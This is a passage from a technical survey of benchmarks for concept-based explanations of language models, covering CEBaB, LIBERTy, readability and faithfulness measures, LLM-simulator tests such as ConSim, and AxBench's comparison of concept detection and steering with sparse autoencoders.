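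| T-CAV | Takes a small step in the concept's direction | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Averages the concept's contribution over all sets of other concepts | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second language model to forget the concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Removes directions in the activations that reveal the concept | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

No method beats the sampled review on all three measures. S-Learner has the lowest L2 error, and INLP roughly matches the baseline on direction but is much worse on size. S-Learner is in effect a concept-to-label function q that imitates f, so here a simple q does better than most methods that use the network's internals.

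The L2 column makes some methods look better than they are. T-CAV's three errors are almost what a method would get by estimating effects about a twentieth of the true size in unrelated directions. Yet its L2 error is practically the same as the baseline's, so on this measure the baseline is hardly better than estimating no effect. The cosine distance and norm difference clearly separate T-CAV from the baseline.

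The methods also receive different information. The baseline, S-Learner and conditional expectation take into account whether the food got better or worse. T-CAV and ConceptSHAP don't, so they give the same estimate for both changes and can't get both right. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept from the text. The poor results of these four methods show that they don't predict the effects of these edits well, but T-CAV could still have found the right concept directions.

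### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Human edits are costly and vary between editors. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the text instead. They also developed a matching method that needs less computation. It finds an existing text that is similar to the original but has the changed concept. On CEBaB, rewriting worked better than matching.

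Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, suspect that this result came from the benchmark. People and language models both edit a short review by changing as few words as possible, so a good score may mean only that the model edits like a person. LIBERTy therefore generates its texts from an explicit causal model, a set of equations that state how each concept depends on others and on random noise. GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting concept values, a template and a persona, such as a few facts about the writer's job and hobbies. To make the changed version, the researchers:

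1. keep the original noise, template and persona,
2. set one concept to a new value, and
3. recompute every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next word, so random sampling can't add differences between the texts. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each dataset has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words. The datasets provide 3,247 pairs in total.

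Besides the average of the three CEBaB distances, Toker and colleagues report order-faithfulness. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the measured effects of two concept changes on the same text, and let E₁ and E₂ be the claimed effects:

order-faithfulness = share of classes for which sign(Δ₁ − Δ₂) = sign(E₁ − E₂)

This score suits explanations whose importance values have an arbitrary scale. Random answers would agree with the measured order about half the time. The table averages the results over three datasets and five explained models, except for LEACE, which the researchers tested only on the symptom texts and on models whose activations they could access.

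| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| LEACE (linear removal of the concept) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

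Rewriting, the stronger of the two approaches on CEBaB, orders concept changes no better than chance here. The best matching method measures similarity with a network trained to predict the same label as the explained model. Its error is only 0.16 for DeBERTa, which is the same general type of model as that network and was also trained on the task. For GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on the task, its error is 0.48, close to the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from its network's similarity to some of the models it explains.

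The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In CEBaB, an editor changes what a review says about the service but not what it says about the food. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change the applicant's education and work experience, and the measured effect of gender includes the explained model's response to those changes. A rewriting model that changes only the words about gender could therefore describe the explained model's direct response correctly and still score badly. Different equations in LIBERTy's causal model would also give the same explained model a different reference effect for gender, although Toker and colleagues argue that the causal model need not match the real world because faithfulness concerns only the explained model.

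Toker and colleagues also use the pairs to measure how sensitive the models are to each concept. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which were not trained on the datasets, generally responded less to demographic changes than the models that were. The researchers attribute this to safety training after the models' initial training. A simpler explanation is that these two models had never seen the invented relationships that the others learned. However, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race in the nurse interviews.

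### Influential concepts and readable concepts

CEBaB and LIBERTy start from named concepts, whereas concepts discovered inside a language model still have to be interpreted. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures separately whether such a concept influences the output and whether people can understand it.

They treat a concept as any function a(h) that turns the activations h for one token (a word or part of a word) into a number. This covers a single neuron, a concept activation vector and a unit of a sparse autoencoder. The faithfulness score is the average change in the model's output after a perturbation of h. One perturbation is a tiny step that increases a(h) as fast as possible. The other removes the concept with the smallest possible change to h. If a(h) = v·h, the result is

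h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Li and colleagues measure the change in the output using the training loss, the whole distribution over next tokens, the score of the predicted token or the score of the correct token. CEBaB compares a claimed effect with a measured one, which none of these measures does. An influential concept rates highly on them even if its name is wrong, so they are closer to measures of importance.

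The readability measure uses two groups of tokens. The first contains the tokens that activate a concept most, along with influential words around them, and the second contains the tokens that the concept makes more likely. The measure averages the similarity between pairs of tokens within each group. For example, one sparse-autoencoder unit responded to "north", "west" and "South" and made "bound" and "ward" more likely. In the measure's best version, similarity is the cosine between the tokens' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Other versions count how often words occur together. A rival method has a language model describe the concept from a few examples and then predict the concept's activations from that description.

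The researchers tested these measures with methods from psychology. They scored 100 neurons and 100 sparse-autoencoder units from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A reliable measure should give similar scores when repeated, and also on different sets of text. Cronbach's alpha measures the second kind of consistency:

α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − Σσⱼ² / σ²)

J is the number of text subsets, σⱼ² is the variance of the concepts' scores on subset j, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. If the subsets rank the concepts alike, α is close to 1. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9 on both tests. The language-model score failed the repeat test, and one gradient-based faithfulness measure and two word-count measures failed the test of consistency across texts. The other measures involve no randomness, so the repeat test is easy for them to pass.

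A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Three people rated the concepts' readability from 1 to 5 and agreed fairly well. On the input side, the embedding measure and the language-model score matched their ratings about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.67 and ordinary correlations of 0.68 and 0.70, respectively. On the output side, the embedding measure had a correlation of 0.80, while the language-model score had only 0.12. The embedding measure is also far cheaper, since the language-model score cost about a dollar per concept.

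The evidence for the faithfulness measures is weaker because there were no human ratings or known effects to compare them with. The measures correlated with one another at about 0.5, but some agreement is unsurprising because they all perturb the same activations. Their correlations with readability were only between 0 and 0.3, so choosing concepts that are easy to read will not reliably find the ones that influence the model.

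A T-CAV concept did better than the sparse autoencoder on the representative measures, and the sparse autoencoder did better than single neurons. But the T-CAV result comes from one concept, trained to separate harmful questions from random text, while the other two results are averages over 100 concepts.

### Predicting the model's answers

A concept can be both influential and readable without helping anyone predict the model. Simulatability tests this by asking whether someone who has seen an explanation can guess the model's answers. Because human studies are expensive, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use another language model as the guesser, or simulator. The experiment has three phases:

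1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, optionally, the most important concepts for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the explained model's answers, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each text. Some experiments skip this phase.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's answers for 20 new texts without any explanation of those answers.

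The score is the share of evaluation texts for which the simulator's guess, g(x), equals f(x). This is fidelity with the simulator as the surrogate. Unlike a surrogate that uses concept scores directly, the simulator has to rely on the concepts' names and importances, as a person would. A method that preserves the activations well but describes its concepts with unhelpful words can therefore score badly. f misclassifies half of the 40 texts chosen for each experiment, so a simulator that always gave the true label would match f only about half the time.

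Poché and colleagues tested five ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers that predicted occupations, emotions or the sentiment of film reviews. Of their two baselines, one gave the simulator no explanation, and the other, called NoProjection, treated each unit of the network as a concept. They ran more than 23,000 prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

| Source of the concepts | Average gain over no explanation (points) |
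|---|---|
| Non-negative factorisation | +7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | +3.5 |
| Single units (NoProjection) | +2.1 |
| Principal component analysis | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | −2.8 |

Non-negative factorisation ranked first, but its lead over single units is much smaller than it appears in the table. It works only on networks whose activations can't be negative, so its average covers fewer models. When the two were compared under the same conditions, it beat single units by only 1.0 point. It also ranked first with either Gemini-1.5 Flash or Gemini-1.5 Pro, both more advanced than GPT-4o-mini, as the simulator.

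The simulator did worse with explanations from principal component analysis and singular value decomposition than with no explanation, although such methods can preserve activations well. Across methods, simulatability had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with completeness and 0.46 with a measure of how well the rebuilt activations preserve the model's output. Its correlation with the share of active concepts was −0.62, so methods that used fewer concepts at a time tended to help more. Describing a concept by the five words that activated it most worked better than choosing from labels proposed by a more capable language model.

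The benefit of explanations depends heavily on whether the simulator is given the real class names. When it was, explanations made almost no difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini did the task without using them. The researchers then replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". For the three best extraction methods, explanations raised accuracy by 5.8 points when the simulator was also given example answers, and by 15.0 points when it wasn't. Adding the concepts for individual texts gave no further benefit.

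These gains are weaker evidence that the simulator understands f than they seem. If an explanation links "scalpel" and "surgery" to Class_0, the simulator can work out that the class means "surgeon" and classify the texts from its own knowledge. It would then predict f's correct answers better without having learned why f makes mistakes. Reporting accuracy separately for the texts that f misclassifies would help show whether the simulator understands f or is only classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators don't understand the model they are predicting. They did not check whether people would rank the methods in the same order.

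### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Sparse autoencoders have become a common way to find concepts in language models, and a language model usually names their units. Such a name can be tested in two ways. A unit called "baseball" should become active on texts about baseball, and increasing its activation should make the model write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores these two tests separately, as detection and steering.

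They took 500 concept names for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. For every concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and harder negative examples that used a related word in another sense. The detection score is the AUC on held-out texts. For steering, the model follows ordinary instructions while the tester changes its activations. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and being fluent (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

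score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

It counts as 0 if any part is 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
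| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its existing name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This is direct evidence for the earlier warning that being able to read a concept from the activations doesn't show that the model uses that direction. In the two sparse-autoencoder rows, choosing units with labelled texts likewise greatly improves detection but not steering. The improvement suggests that many of the existing names were wrong or too narrow, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the poor results. Even the improved detector barely beats counting words, so many of these concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

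*Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and also treats detection and steering as separate tasks. AxBench tests concepts that someone has already named, so it doesn't measure how useful the autoencoders are for discovery.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, asked how much better the units would steer with better names. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each unit, they counted how often it was active in a post, predicted the tag when this share passed a threshold, and scored the match with a modified F1:

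F1 = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, which they set to 0.001. For a tag on 5% of posts, w is about 53, so one false alarm counts as much as 53 missed posts. They dropped rare tags and units that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best unit-tag pairs.

In several settings, these units steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench, though less well overall than prompting. Some units are therefore much better at steering than AxBench suggested. This doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder can steer towards any concept a user requests, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench needed a unit for every concept on its list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. But the gap between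 steering with these units and prompting nearly closed on including the concept, which easier concepts alone would not fully explain.

Removing the filter for units likely to affect the output lowered the steering scores only modestly. Detection therefore seems to be a useful guide to steering when a unit matches its label very well, even though AxBench found no such benefit when it chose the best available unit for each concept.

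The steering scores also depend on the language model that judges the answers. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that matched the intended topic but scored 0 for including it. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the automatic judge on some criteria, but the trial didn't show clearly whether the judge favours one steering method over another.
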